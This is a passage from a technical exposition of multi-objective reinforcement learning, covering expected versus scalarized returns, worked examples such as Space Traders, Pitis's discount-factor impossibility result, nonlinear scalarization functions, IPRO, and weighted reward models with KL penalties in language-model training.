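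With min(x, y), the state has no single best action, because the better choice depends on the rewards already received. An agent that already has (4, 0) gets a utility of min(4, 4) = 4 by choosing (0, 4), but min(8, 0) = 0 by choosing (4, 0). For an agent that already has (0, 4), the better choice is (4, 0). Applying the utility to each reward separately does not solve this, since min(4, 0) and min(0, 4) are both 0 and every policy would score 0.

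A policy that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time, so its ESR is 2. A policy that remembers the first reward gets 4 in every episode. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) has an example with the same two scores. Memory is unnecessary here under SER, because an agent that tosses a coin in the second step averages (4, 4) and has an SER of 4. Half of that agent's episodes still end at (8, 0) or (0, 8).

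### Adding the accrued reward to the state

For ESR, the remedy is to include the reward accrued so far in the state. In the example, "(4, 0) so far" and "(0, 4) so far" are then different states, each with its own best action.

The rewards must also add up to the right total. Kim and colleagues pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility of everything accrued:

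new reward = u(accrued + r) − u(accrued)

The first step simply earns u(r). When the agent adds up these rewards over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and only the utility of the full return remains. An episode with (4, 0) followed by (0, 4) earns min(4, 0) = 0 in the first step and min(4, 4) − min(4, 0) = 4 in the second, for a total of 4. The result is an ordinary decision process with one reward, so the Bellman equation holds again and standard algorithms work. (Kim and colleagues treat episodes of fixed length without discounting, and also include the time step in the state.)

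The main drawback is a much larger state space. If two rewards can each be any whole number from 0 to 10 at every step, there are 301² = 90,601 possible pairs of totals after 30 steps, and the agent may have to treat each pair differently. If rewards can take any value in a range, the new state space is generally continuous even when the original one was finite. A large network can generalize across similar totals, but it still has more to learn.

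The agent also has to keep observing its rewards after training, as stated in the title of the 2026 paper. This is a problem if the rewards came from human ratings or from equipment available only in the laboratory.

None of this is necessary when an episode consists of one decision. If a language model receives its vector reward for a complete response, no reward has accrued beforehand, so training for ESR only requires applying u to each response's scores.

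### A dominated policy in Space Traders

The accrued reward does not solve the problem for SER when transitions are random. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) show this in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* with a small problem called Space Traders. A trader flies to another planet with a shipment and returns with the payment, choosing one of three routes each way. The first objective is 1 if the whole trip succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the second is minus the time taken.

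| Route | Outward: chance of success | Outward: average time | Return: chance of success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time among policies whose overall chance of success is above 88%. The best deterministic policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which has an expected return of (0.9, −14.5). (The return journey takes place in only 90% of episodes, so it adds 9 to the average time.)

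A value-based agent learns the value vector of each action in each state and applies the user's rule to choose between actions. When it reaches the other planet, its accrued reward for success is 0 whichever route it took. Of the three ways back, teleporting fails the 88% test, while the direct route passes with 90% and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always returns directly.

Given that choice, the overall chance of success is 90% if the agent flies out indirectly, 81% if it flies out directly and 76.5% if it teleports. Only the first is above 88%, so the agent chooses to fly out indirectly and come back directly, with an expected return of (0.9, −19.9). The policy it misses has the same chance of success and takes 5.4 fewer units of time on average.

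The agent mistakenly applies the 88% test to the return journey alone. Whether a 10% risk on the way back is acceptable depends on how many trips fail on the way out, but when an agent has arrived safely, its state and accrued reward don't record those failures. In general, an action's contribution to SER depends on the policy's average return over all episodes, including those that never reach the current state.

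Changing the criterion to ESR would not help this user. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so a threshold on every episode would force the agent to take the indirect route both ways, at an average time of 22. A weighted sum cannot find the missed policy either, because that policy lies in a dent. As in the previous section, a mixture can beat it. Always returning indirectly, but teleporting out on a random 65% of trips and flying out indirectly on the rest, gives (0.9025, −13.225). Vamplew and colleagues point out, however, that many users will prefer a policy that behaves more consistently.

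Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller test in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. They trained the agent 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each, and counted how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy.

| Method | Best policy found, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1 |
| Original method, learning rate reduced to zero | 0 |
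| Penalty of 1 for failure | 10 |
| Penalty of 1 for failure, learning rate reduced to zero | 20 |
| Penalty of 1 for failure, with an extra state on the direct outward route | 0 |
| Tracking average returns across episodes | 15 |

Gradually reducing the learning rate removes most of the noise from the value estimates. With this change and the original rewards, all 20 runs ended at the dominated policy, so noise did not cause the failure to find the best policy. The one success under the original method was probably due to noise.

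Penalizing failure works because the agent keeps track of expected rather than actual accrued rewards. After a direct outward flight, its expected reward is −0.1 instead of 0, so it can account for how much risk it has already taken. But this stops working when the extra state delays the failure, because the accrued reward for the outward flight no longer includes the penalty. Tracking average returns across episodes addresses the cause more directly, though it still failed in a quarter of the runs.

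A method that adjusts the policy as a whole avoids the problem of deciding state by state. For a smooth utility function, a small change in the policy changes SER by approximately

∇u(V) · ΔV

where ∇u(V) is the list of slopes of u at the current value vector V. This is a weighted sum again, but the weights change as the policy improves. The agent has only an estimate of V, however, and putting an estimate into a nonlinear function introduces a bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that overcomes this bias for concave utilities. To get within ε of the best utility, it needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε², the best rate known for a single reward.

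### Plans that change along the way

With a nonlinear utility of the average return, the best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez describe an agent that earns a reward of (1, 0) in one state and then moves to another, where it can choose a reward of (2, 20) or (3, 1). The utility of a return (x, y) is √(x² + 1) + y/20.

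From the first state, the total (3, 20) scores 4.16 and (4, 1) scores 4.17, so the agent should plan to take (3, 1). From the second state, (2, 20) scores 3.24 and (3, 1) scores 3.21, so an agent that starts there should take (2, 20). No policy, even a randomized one, is best from both states. A continuous utility function guarantees that each state has a best stationary policy, but not that a single policy is best for all states.

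The weighted sum guarantees a policy that is best from every state if all objectives use the same discount factor. Pitis (2023) gives an example with different discount factors in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Each day, an agent chooses between play, which earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have a weight of 1, so the agent ranks plans by the sum of the two discounted returns.

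| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. If it keeps reconsidering, it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

From today's point of view, a day of play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.27, so work should win tomorrow. Relative to play, the weight of work grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day:

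Σₜ (0.5ᵗ × play reward + 0.9ᵗ × work reward) = Σₜ 0.5ᵗ × (play reward + 1.8ᵗ × work reward)

The reward in the last bracket depends on the day as well as the action, so it is not an ordinary Markov reward, which may depend only on the current state and action. The utility is still linear here, and SER and ESR still agree, but summing the rewards at each step with one set of fixed weights no longer works.

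### The impossibility result

Pitis proves that this problem cannot be avoided by choosing a cleverer formula. The theorem considers preferences over policies and starting states, and makes four assumptions:

- Each objective's preferences, and the combined preferences, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Preferences are dynamically consistent: today's ranking of tomorrow's options is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
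- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so are the combined preferences (Pareto indifference).
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and every objective has some influence.

Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply, by Harsanyi's theorem, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply a Bellman equation, though its discount factor may depend on the state and the action.

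The proof compares two ways of continuing after the same first action. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the two continuations in value for each objective, measured from the next state on. The reward for the first action is the same in both cases and cancels. One can now calculate the difference in combined value by discounting each objective separately and then adding, or by adding first and then applying a combined discount factor γ. Both calculations must give the same answer:

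w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

If the two continuations have equal value under the second objective but not the first, Δ₂ is zero and the equation gives γ = γ₁. If they have equal value only under the first objective, it gives γ = γ₂. Mixing policies can produce both cases, provided there are at least three policies and none is a mixture of the other two. So the two discount factors must be equal, which rules out using 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other.

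There is no contradiction when the discount factors are equal, and Pitis regards the result as support for the weighted sum in that case. The theorem also matters less when the discount factors do not express real preferences about time. Developers sometimes choose a discount factor to stabilize training, and they can then use the same one for every objective.

### Weights that depend on the past

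Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the agent's history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of objective i by γᵢ/γ. It stores only one extra number per objective instead of its whole history, and including these numbers in the state makes the combined reward Markov again.

With a combined discount factor of 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent now goes to work as planned. The theorem does not determine the combined discount factor, and Pitis leaves the choice open as a question about values rather than mathematics.

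With this fix, the first day's preferences determine all later choices. After 20 days, the weight of play is less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was, even if the person the agent works for would still enjoy a day off. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which moves the weights partway back toward the current preferences at each step. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the past to keep.

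In Pitis's example, the agent's preference for playing immediately gradually changes, over ten days, to a preference for playing once every ten days. All values here are measured by the first day's preferences. With η = 1 the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200. With η = 0 it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. With η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105, so the agent can follow the later preferences and lose little value by the earlier ones.

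## Nonlinear scalarization functions and how they are optimized

Methods whose weights depend on the past still use a weighted sum. For users whose utility is nonlinear, the main alternatives are Chebyshev scalarization, thresholded lexicographic ordering, the generalized Gini function and the product of the objectives. Researchers usually apply these functions to the average return, an approach called the scalarized expected returns (SER) criterion.

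The two-state example shows how they differ. Its four deterministic policies have the values A (4, 8.5), B (6.5, 8), C (12.5, 2) and D (10, 2.5), and no weighted sum selects D.

### Chebyshev scalarization and its smooth version

Chebyshev scalarization starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best achievable value on each objective. In the example this is (12.5, 8.5), with the first number from C and the second from A. A policy's score is its largest weighted shortfall,

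maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

and the lowest score wins. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Weighted shortfall, first objective | Weighted shortfall, second objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.675 | 0 | 4.675 |
| B | 3.3 | 0.225 | 3.3 |
| C | 0 | 2.925 | 2.925 |
| D | 1.375 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

D scores best, as it does for any first weight between 0.5 and about 0.72. To target a particular policy, one can set the weights in inverse proportion to its shortfalls. For D, which falls short by 2.5 and 6, this gives about 0.71 and 0.29. Both weighted shortfalls are then equal, so a policy can only score better than D by beating it on both objectives. No policy can do that to a Pareto optimal one, so the method can find policies in dents in the Pareto front.

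The Chebyshev function counts only the worst shortfall, so (1, 2) and (1, 1) can get the same score although the first dominates the second. The usual remedy is to add a small weighted sum as a tiebreaker, which gives the augmented Chebyshev function. The result also depends on the ideal point and the units of each objective.

The maximum also has a kink where the worst objective changes. On either side of it, the slope depends on one objective and ignores the others, which makes gradient-based training jerky. The smooth version, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2024, replaces the maximum with

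μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ)

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. As μ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Chebyshev score. As μ grows, the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum, so too much smoothing defeats the purpose. With the weights above and μ = 0.5, D still beats C by 2.73 to 2.93. With μ = 2, C beats D by 3.34 to 3.53.

### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by priority and sets a threshold t for every objective except the last. It compares two policies first on

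min(V₁, t₁)

and moves on to the next objective only if they tie. The Space Traders user, who wants the fastest policy with a chance of success above 88%, has a rule of this kind. The idea of combining priorities with minimum thresholds goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári.

With a threshold of 10 on the first objective, C and D both pass, and D wins because it is better on the second. This suits users who need a minimum amount of the first objective and have no use for more. However, any policy that falls just short of the threshold loses to every policy that meets it. A policy worth (9.99, 8) therefore loses to D, though few users would make that choice. Gradient methods need a different formulation, such as a constraint, because clipping removes the first objective's slope above the threshold and the second objective has no influence until the first reaches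 it.

### The generalized Gini function and the product

The generalized Gini function is meant for fairness, for example when each objective is the welfare of a different person. It sorts the values from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the largest weight:

w₁V₍₁₎ + w₂V₍₂₎ + … + wₙV₍ₙ₎

Here V₍₁₎ is the smallest value, and the weights decrease. Each weight applies to a rank, so swapping two people's values doesn't change the score. A transfer from someone better off to someone worse off raises the score, as long as it does not reverse their order.

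*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) lists the function's special cases. The function equals the minimum when all the weight is on the smallest value, and the average when the weights are equal. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, maximizing the function raises the smallest value first, then the second smallest, and so on. Sorting makes sense only if the values are comparable, so the function is hard to justify for objectives measured in different units, such as minutes and euros.

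The product function, or Nash function after the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the gains over a baseline n:

(V₁ − n₁)(V₂ − n₂)…(Vₙ − nₙ)

To maximize the product of average returns, one can maximize the sum of their logarithms, which gives the same ranking and is concave. Under expected scalarized returns (ESR), the product and the sum of logarithms can rank policies differently, because each is computed per episode and then averaged.

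Doubling the scale of one objective doubles every product, so the ranking doesn't change. This is an advantage over Chebyshev and Gini. But the function requires values above the baseline, and the best value depends on which baseline is chosen. With randomizing, the best value in the example is (7.25, 7.25) for a baseline of (0, 0) and (8.25, 6.25) for a baseline of (4, 2), the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front.

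### Why a weighted sum reaches the same face

The next table shows what each function selects, first from the four deterministic policies and then from all stochastic ones.

| Function | Best deterministic policy | Best value with randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, weights 0.55 and 0.45 | D | (9.575, 4.925) |
| Threshold of 10 on the first objective | D | (10, 4.5) |
| Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | B | (7.25, 7.25) |
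| Product, baseline (0, 0) | B | (7.25, 7.25) |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | B or C | anything from B to C |

With equal weights, Chebyshev scalarization selects (9.25, 5.25) if the policy may randomize, because this point falls short of the ideal point by 3.25 on both objectives.

All the values in the last column lie on the line from B to C, where every point has the same equally weighted sum. The nonlinear functions therefore select among policies that tie for best under that sum.

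This is true in general when the set of achievable value vectors is convex. Let V\* be the value that maximizes an increasing utility function u, and let V be any other achievable value. Because the set is convex, the agent can also achieve a point slightly closer to V. Moving there changes the utility in proportion to

∇u(V\*) · (V − V\*)

This cannot be positive, or V\* would not be the best. So ∇u(V\*) · V is never larger than ∇u(V\*) · V\*, and V\* maximizes a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of u at V\*. These slopes are nonnegative because u is increasing. If u is concave, any point that maximizes the weighted sum given by the slopes of u at that point is also the best point overall. For concave functions with kinks, such as Chebyshev (with the sign reversed) and Gini, at least one set of slopes that fits at the kink gives suitable weights.

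For the product, the slopes at (7.25, 7.25) are equal, so the matching weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The Chebyshev result in the table also matches equal weights, although its own weights are 0.55 and 0.45. Chebyshev weights are not interchangeable with those of a weighted sum, where 0.55 and 0.45 would give C instead.

The nonlinear function determines both the linear weights and which of the tied policies to choose. None of this applies if the policy must be deterministic, because D is the best policy under two of the nonlinear functions but under no weighted sum.

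Treating thresholds as constraints leads to the same face. Training programs often enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which raises an objective's weight while the objective is below its threshold and lowers the weight afterwards. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore classify one such method, C-MORL, as a weighted sum whose weights adapt during training.

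### Fair policies and the convex coverage set

Siddique and colleagues claim that the convex coverage set always contains a policy that maximizes the Gini function. In their proof, they fix one ordering of the objectives, which turns the function into a weighted sum, and note that the set contains a policy that maximizes that sum. They then say the same holds for every ordering. But a policy's Gini score is the lowest of these sums, and a policy that maximizes the sum for one ordering can have a low sum for another.

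Suppose the only policies are deterministic, with values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the Gini weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first two policies score 1 and the third scores 4. But the third lies below the line between the first two, so it is not in the convex coverage set, and the claim is false here. If the agent can randomize, an even mixture of the first two has value (5, 5) and scores 5. That mixture ties for best at equal weights, so it belongs to the set under the paper's definition. The claim is therefore right for stochastic policies and average returns if the set includes ties. A set that lists only (10, 0) and (0, 10) is enough only if the user can mix them.

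The paper's algorithms change envelope Q-learning so that it selects actions by their Gini score. One version also adds the accrued reward to the state, and another randomizes as well. Siddique and colleagues compared them with three other methods, using five random seeds, on managing sea otters and the abalones they eat, gathering three kinds of resources, and advertising seven products. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tests, as expected, since the other methods were not trained for that score. The randomizing version also had the highest hypervolume in each test. On resource gathering it scored much higher than ordinary envelope Q-learning, 24.4 against 17.5 (in units of 100,000). On advertising the scores were 10.62 and 10.55 (in billions), a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

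### Following the slopes

For a smooth utility, a small change in the policy affects SER like a weighted sum, as the previous section noted. If θ stands for the parameters of a stochastic policy, the gradient is

∇θ u(V) = Σᵢ (∂u/∂Vᵢ) ∇θVᵢ

The program runs some episodes with the current policy and averages their returns to estimate V. It then calculates the partial derivatives of u at that estimate, uses them as the reward weights for one ordinary policy-gradient update, and repeats the process.

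The updates need to be small. Suppose a developer wants to maximize log x + log y in the two-state example and starts at B. The slopes there are 1/6.5 and 1/8, which correspond to weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. Solving the weighted problem completely with these weights gives C. At C the first weight is only 0.14, which makes A the best policy. At A it is 0.68, which makes C the best policy again, so the process would alternate between A and C forever. With small steps, the policy moves from B toward C and settles near (7.25, 7.25), where the weights are equal and no move along the line between B and C increases the objective.

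Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divide and Conquer* that some methods provably converge to the best policy when policies are stochastic and the scalarization function is concave. The problem is much harder for deterministic policies. If they may use memory, even finding one Pareto optimal policy that beats a given point is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case.

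### Chebyshev scalarization in Q-learning

*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) describes an early test of Chebyshev scalarization in reinforcement learning. Its algorithm kept a separate Q-learning table for each objective and chose the action whose estimates had the smallest Chebyshev score. The ideal point was unknown, so the algorithm used the best value seen so far on each objective plus a small constant.

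The first test was Deep Sea Treasure, with 11 sets of weights. The second, with 64 sets, was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley in as little time and with as few accelerations and reversals as possible. Each experiment ran for 500 iterations and was repeated 50 times.

| Test | Measure | Weighted sum | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Pareto optimal policies found, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
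| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 762 | 938 |
| Mountain Car | Non-dominated policies found | 25 | 38 |
| Mountain Car | Hypervolume, in millions | 15.7 | 23.0 |

The Mountain Car front has 470 policies, so both methods found only a small part of it. On Deep Sea Treasure, Shah and Jeewa later found three of the ten solutions with Chebyshev scalarization, so the result depends heavily on the setup.

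Van Moffaert and colleagues also found six different optimal policies in a single run with fixed weights (0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure), which they count as an advantage. It may be one for a robot that has to collect several options in one run, but a fixed utility function normally has a single best value, so the user's weights did not determine which policy came out. One likely reason is that the ideal point moves during learning. Another is that the method compares only future rewards with the ideal point. After a submarine has traveled for ten steps, the method no longer counts those steps, so the score for each treasure changes along the way. The previous section described this problem for nonlinear utilities in general.

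### IPRO

Röpke and colleagues propose Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which tries to find the whole Pareto front instead of the best policy for one user. It can do this for any class of policies, as long as the developer can solve a series of constrained single-objective problems.

Each problem has a referent r, a point that the new policy has to beat on every objective. In the experiments, the program looks for such a policy by maximizing the augmented Chebyshev function

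minᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ)

where λᵢ is 1 divided by the range of objective i, and ρ is the strength of the tiebreaker. Without the tiebreaker, only policies that beat the referent on every objective score above zero, but the winner may be only weakly Pareto optimal. With it, the winner is Pareto optimal but may miss the target region. The alternative is to maximize the plain sum of the objectives with the referent as a constraint, which avoids this trade-off.

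Each search rules out part of the remaining space. If it succeeds, the program can discard everything the new policy dominates and everything that would beat the new policy on all objectives, since the search would have found that instead. If it fails, nothing achievable beats the referent on every objective (or not by more than the tolerance), so the program doesn't need to search that region again.

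The table below shows the method applied to the four deterministic policies of the two-state example, with exact searches and no tiebreaker. The last column gives an upper bound on the distance from any undiscovered Pareto optimal value to the nearest one found, measured on the objective where the two values differ more.

| Step | Referent | Result | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize each objective alone | none | A and C | 6.5 |
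| First search | (4, 2) | B | 6 |
| Second search | (6.5, 2) | D | 3.5 |
| Third search | (6.5, 2.5) | no policy | 0.5 |

After the first search, for example, any undiscovered policy must lie below either (6.5, 8.5) or (12.5, 8). The second corner is 6 away from both B and C, which gives the bound. The next search finds D.

The bound never increases, and the method stops when it falls to a tolerance τ chosen by the user. If kᵢ is the range of objective i divided by τ, rounded up, the number of searches is at most

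k₁k₂…kₙ − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(kₙ − 1)

With a tolerance of a tenth of each range, this is at most 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four, so the worst case grows quickly with the number of objectives. The guarantee also assumes that every search gives the right answer, which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to do. IPRO therefore corrects its records when a later result contradicts an earlier one.

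Röpke and colleagues tested deterministic policies with memory. They included the accrued reward in the state and ran the searches with three standard algorithms: PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). They compared IPRO with GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning, which both use weighted sums, and with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), a method designed for environments without randomness. The table shows the error, which is the distance to the worst-covered point on the front, averaged over five seeds. They used the pooled best solutions from all methods and runs as the true front.

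| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3 objectives) | Reacher (4 objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The weighted-sum methods did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, where most solutions lie in dents in the front. They did best on Minecart, which was designed to have a convex front and in which a cart mines two kinds of ore while saving fuel. In Reacher, a robot arm has to stay close to four balls at once. The front there is mostly convex, yet IPRO with either policy-gradient algorithm had the lowest errors, so weighted sums can fall short for reasons other than dents.

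IPRO generally needed more experience than its competitors because it learns one policy at a time. The DQN version was the least reliable of the three. It uses the rewards accrued in the current episode, but the utility function applies to their average over episodes. The same mismatch caused trouble in Space Traders.

### Four nonlinear versions of PPO that failed

Ambadkar and colleagues tried to make PPO find policies in dents by building nonlinear functions into its updates. PPO limits its updates by clipping: once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one has moved by a set amount (20% in their experiments) in the direction that the advantage favors, moving it further earns nothing. All four attempts made training unstable or lost the benefit they were meant to bring:

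- **Smooth maximum.** This version combined the objectives' PPO losses with a log-sum-exp formula like the one in smooth Chebyshev. With strong curvature, one objective dominated each update and training became unstable. With weak curvature, the method behaved like a weighted sum.
- **Anchors.** This version added a bonus to the advantage for the gap between the current value and a good solution found earlier. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't indicate which action is better.
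- **Nash weights.** This version weighted each objective by 1 divided by its gain over a baseline, which is the slope of the log product. When the gain is small, an estimate that is off by a little changes the weight a lot. Limiting the weights made them steadier but no longer gave the Nash solution.
- **Hybrid.** This version used a nonlinear function only where clipping was inactive. The weighting then changed abruptly whenever an objective crossed that boundary.

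Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that the clipping range suits a loss proportional to the advantage, and that curvature makes the range too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. Their own method is linear, and they accept that it can't reach policies in dents in the Pareto front. They give no numbers for the failures they describe, so it is hard to judge how badly each version did or how much tuning it received.

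The explanation also seems too broad, because IPRO with PPO found the complete Deep Sea Treasure front in every run while maximizing a nonlinear function. The difference may be where the function is applied. IPRO applies it to the policy's average return, so the slopes act as ordinary weights for each update. The smooth maximum is applied to PPO's losses, which measure how much an update improves on the previous policy. With normalized advantages, these losses all start near zero, whether an objective's return is high or low. The Nash version calculated its weights from the value of the current state, but SER requires the slopes at the policy's overall average return. Replacing the per-state estimates with a single global estimate made the weights stable. The researchers rejected this version as not adaptive enough, but it is closer to the correct gradient for SER.

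### Smooth Chebyshev on a harder benchmark

PPO can also be combined with a nonlinear function by applying the function to the rewards before training. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with smooth Chebyshev scalarization. The benchmark is a simulated city in which an agent divides resources such as water and labor among competing demands. A single policy receives the user's weights and has to adapt to them. Testing uses the deterministic version of the policy, so it matters whether the Pareto front has dents.

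The method had trouble on two problems with non-convex, discontinuous fronts, called 1c and 3b. In 1c, some objectives stay at zero until production exceeds five units. The agent often wasted resources by producing only a few units of such a good. Many of its solutions had a value of zero on one objective and differed only on the other, so just one of them could be Pareto optimal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that smooth Chebyshev handles non-convex fronts better than a weighted sum does, but still has limits when the front is also discontinuous.

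The scalarization function may not be the main cause, because these problems combine dents with sparse rewards and sudden jumps, and 3b has five objectives. A function can rank the right policy first and still give the learner no signal that it is getting closer to that policy. For example, going from three units of production to four adds nothing to the reward, and the learner can't tell from any transformation of that reward that a sixth unit would increase it.

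The comparison with other methods, over five seeds and up to a million steps, was also mixed. Pareto Set Learning, another method that takes the user's weights as input, had the highest hypervolume on most problems. But on three problems with five objectives, including 3b, only 9% to 22% of its solutions were non-dominated. PPO with smooth Chebyshev had a higher share of non-dominated solutions overall and was the most robust on the hardest sparse and non-convex problems.

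## Weighted sums of reward models in language-model training

These nonlinear functions are rare in language-model training. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), Lu and Jiang describe the usual practice as combining the objectives into one score with weights that are either fixed or adjusted during training. With fixed weights and a KL penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula, which settles part of a dispute about whether weighted sums miss good trade-offs in language models.

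### From several scores to one

In each training step, every reward model scores the language model's new responses, and PPO or GRPO trains the language model on the weighted sum of the scores. Song (2026) points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that training uses only sampled responses, so no choice of weights can reinforce a response that is never sampled.

Some of the rewards are simple rules. *Magistral* (2025), the training report for a reasoning model from Mistral, describes two. In early experiments on math and coding problems, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward if a classifier found the same language in all three parts of the text it checked. They also used a soft length penalty, which lowers the reward when the output gets close to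 the maximum length.

The 0.1 bonus determines how much switching languages must improve accuracy to increase the model's expected reward. If a correct answer earned 1 point, for example, switching would increase it whenever the chance of a correct answer rose by more than ten percentage points. The developers say their changes kept the model in the user's language without hurting its reasoning. Since they changed the training problems as well as the reward, it is unclear how much the bonus contributed.

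In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) combine two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with a formula that scores conciseness. The formula gives 4 points to a response of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and subtracts one point for every further 50 tokens. The researchers multiply the outputs of their own reward models by 5 to match the scale of a published reward model, and set the KL coefficient to 0.02.

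*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three rewards, each a rule that returns 0 or 1. One checks whether the solution to a math problem is correct, another whether it is short, and the third whether it is clearly laid out. The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-8B, trained using GRPO with fixed weights. Each figure is an average over the non-dominated versions of the model saved during training.

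| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy barely changed accuracy. One likely reason is that these objectives hardly conflict, since the same solution can be correct, short and clear.

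A developer with a single reward model may also be using a weighted sum without knowing it. Suppose half of the annotators who compare responses give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. If the reward model learns the average of their scores, it gives each objective a weight of 0.5, which nobody chose. Zhong and colleagues derive this result for any mix of annotators and use it to argue for collecting separate judgments on each objective.

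### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt and let q be any probability distribution over complete responses. Training tries to maximize

average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and r(y) = w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y) is the weighted reward of response y. The best distribution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response therefore keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its weighted reward divided by the penalty strength.

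Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give a short proof for a general reward. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the training objective, and writing out the KL divergence as the average of log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) under q, makes the reference probabilities cancel. What remains is

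β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only optimum. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no reward can make π\* produce it.

### What the formula implies

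For any two responses a and b,

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. Only the ratios would matter without a penalty. When Zhong and colleagues multiply the scores from their reward models by 5 and set β to 0.02, the optimum is the same as for the original scores with β at 0.004.

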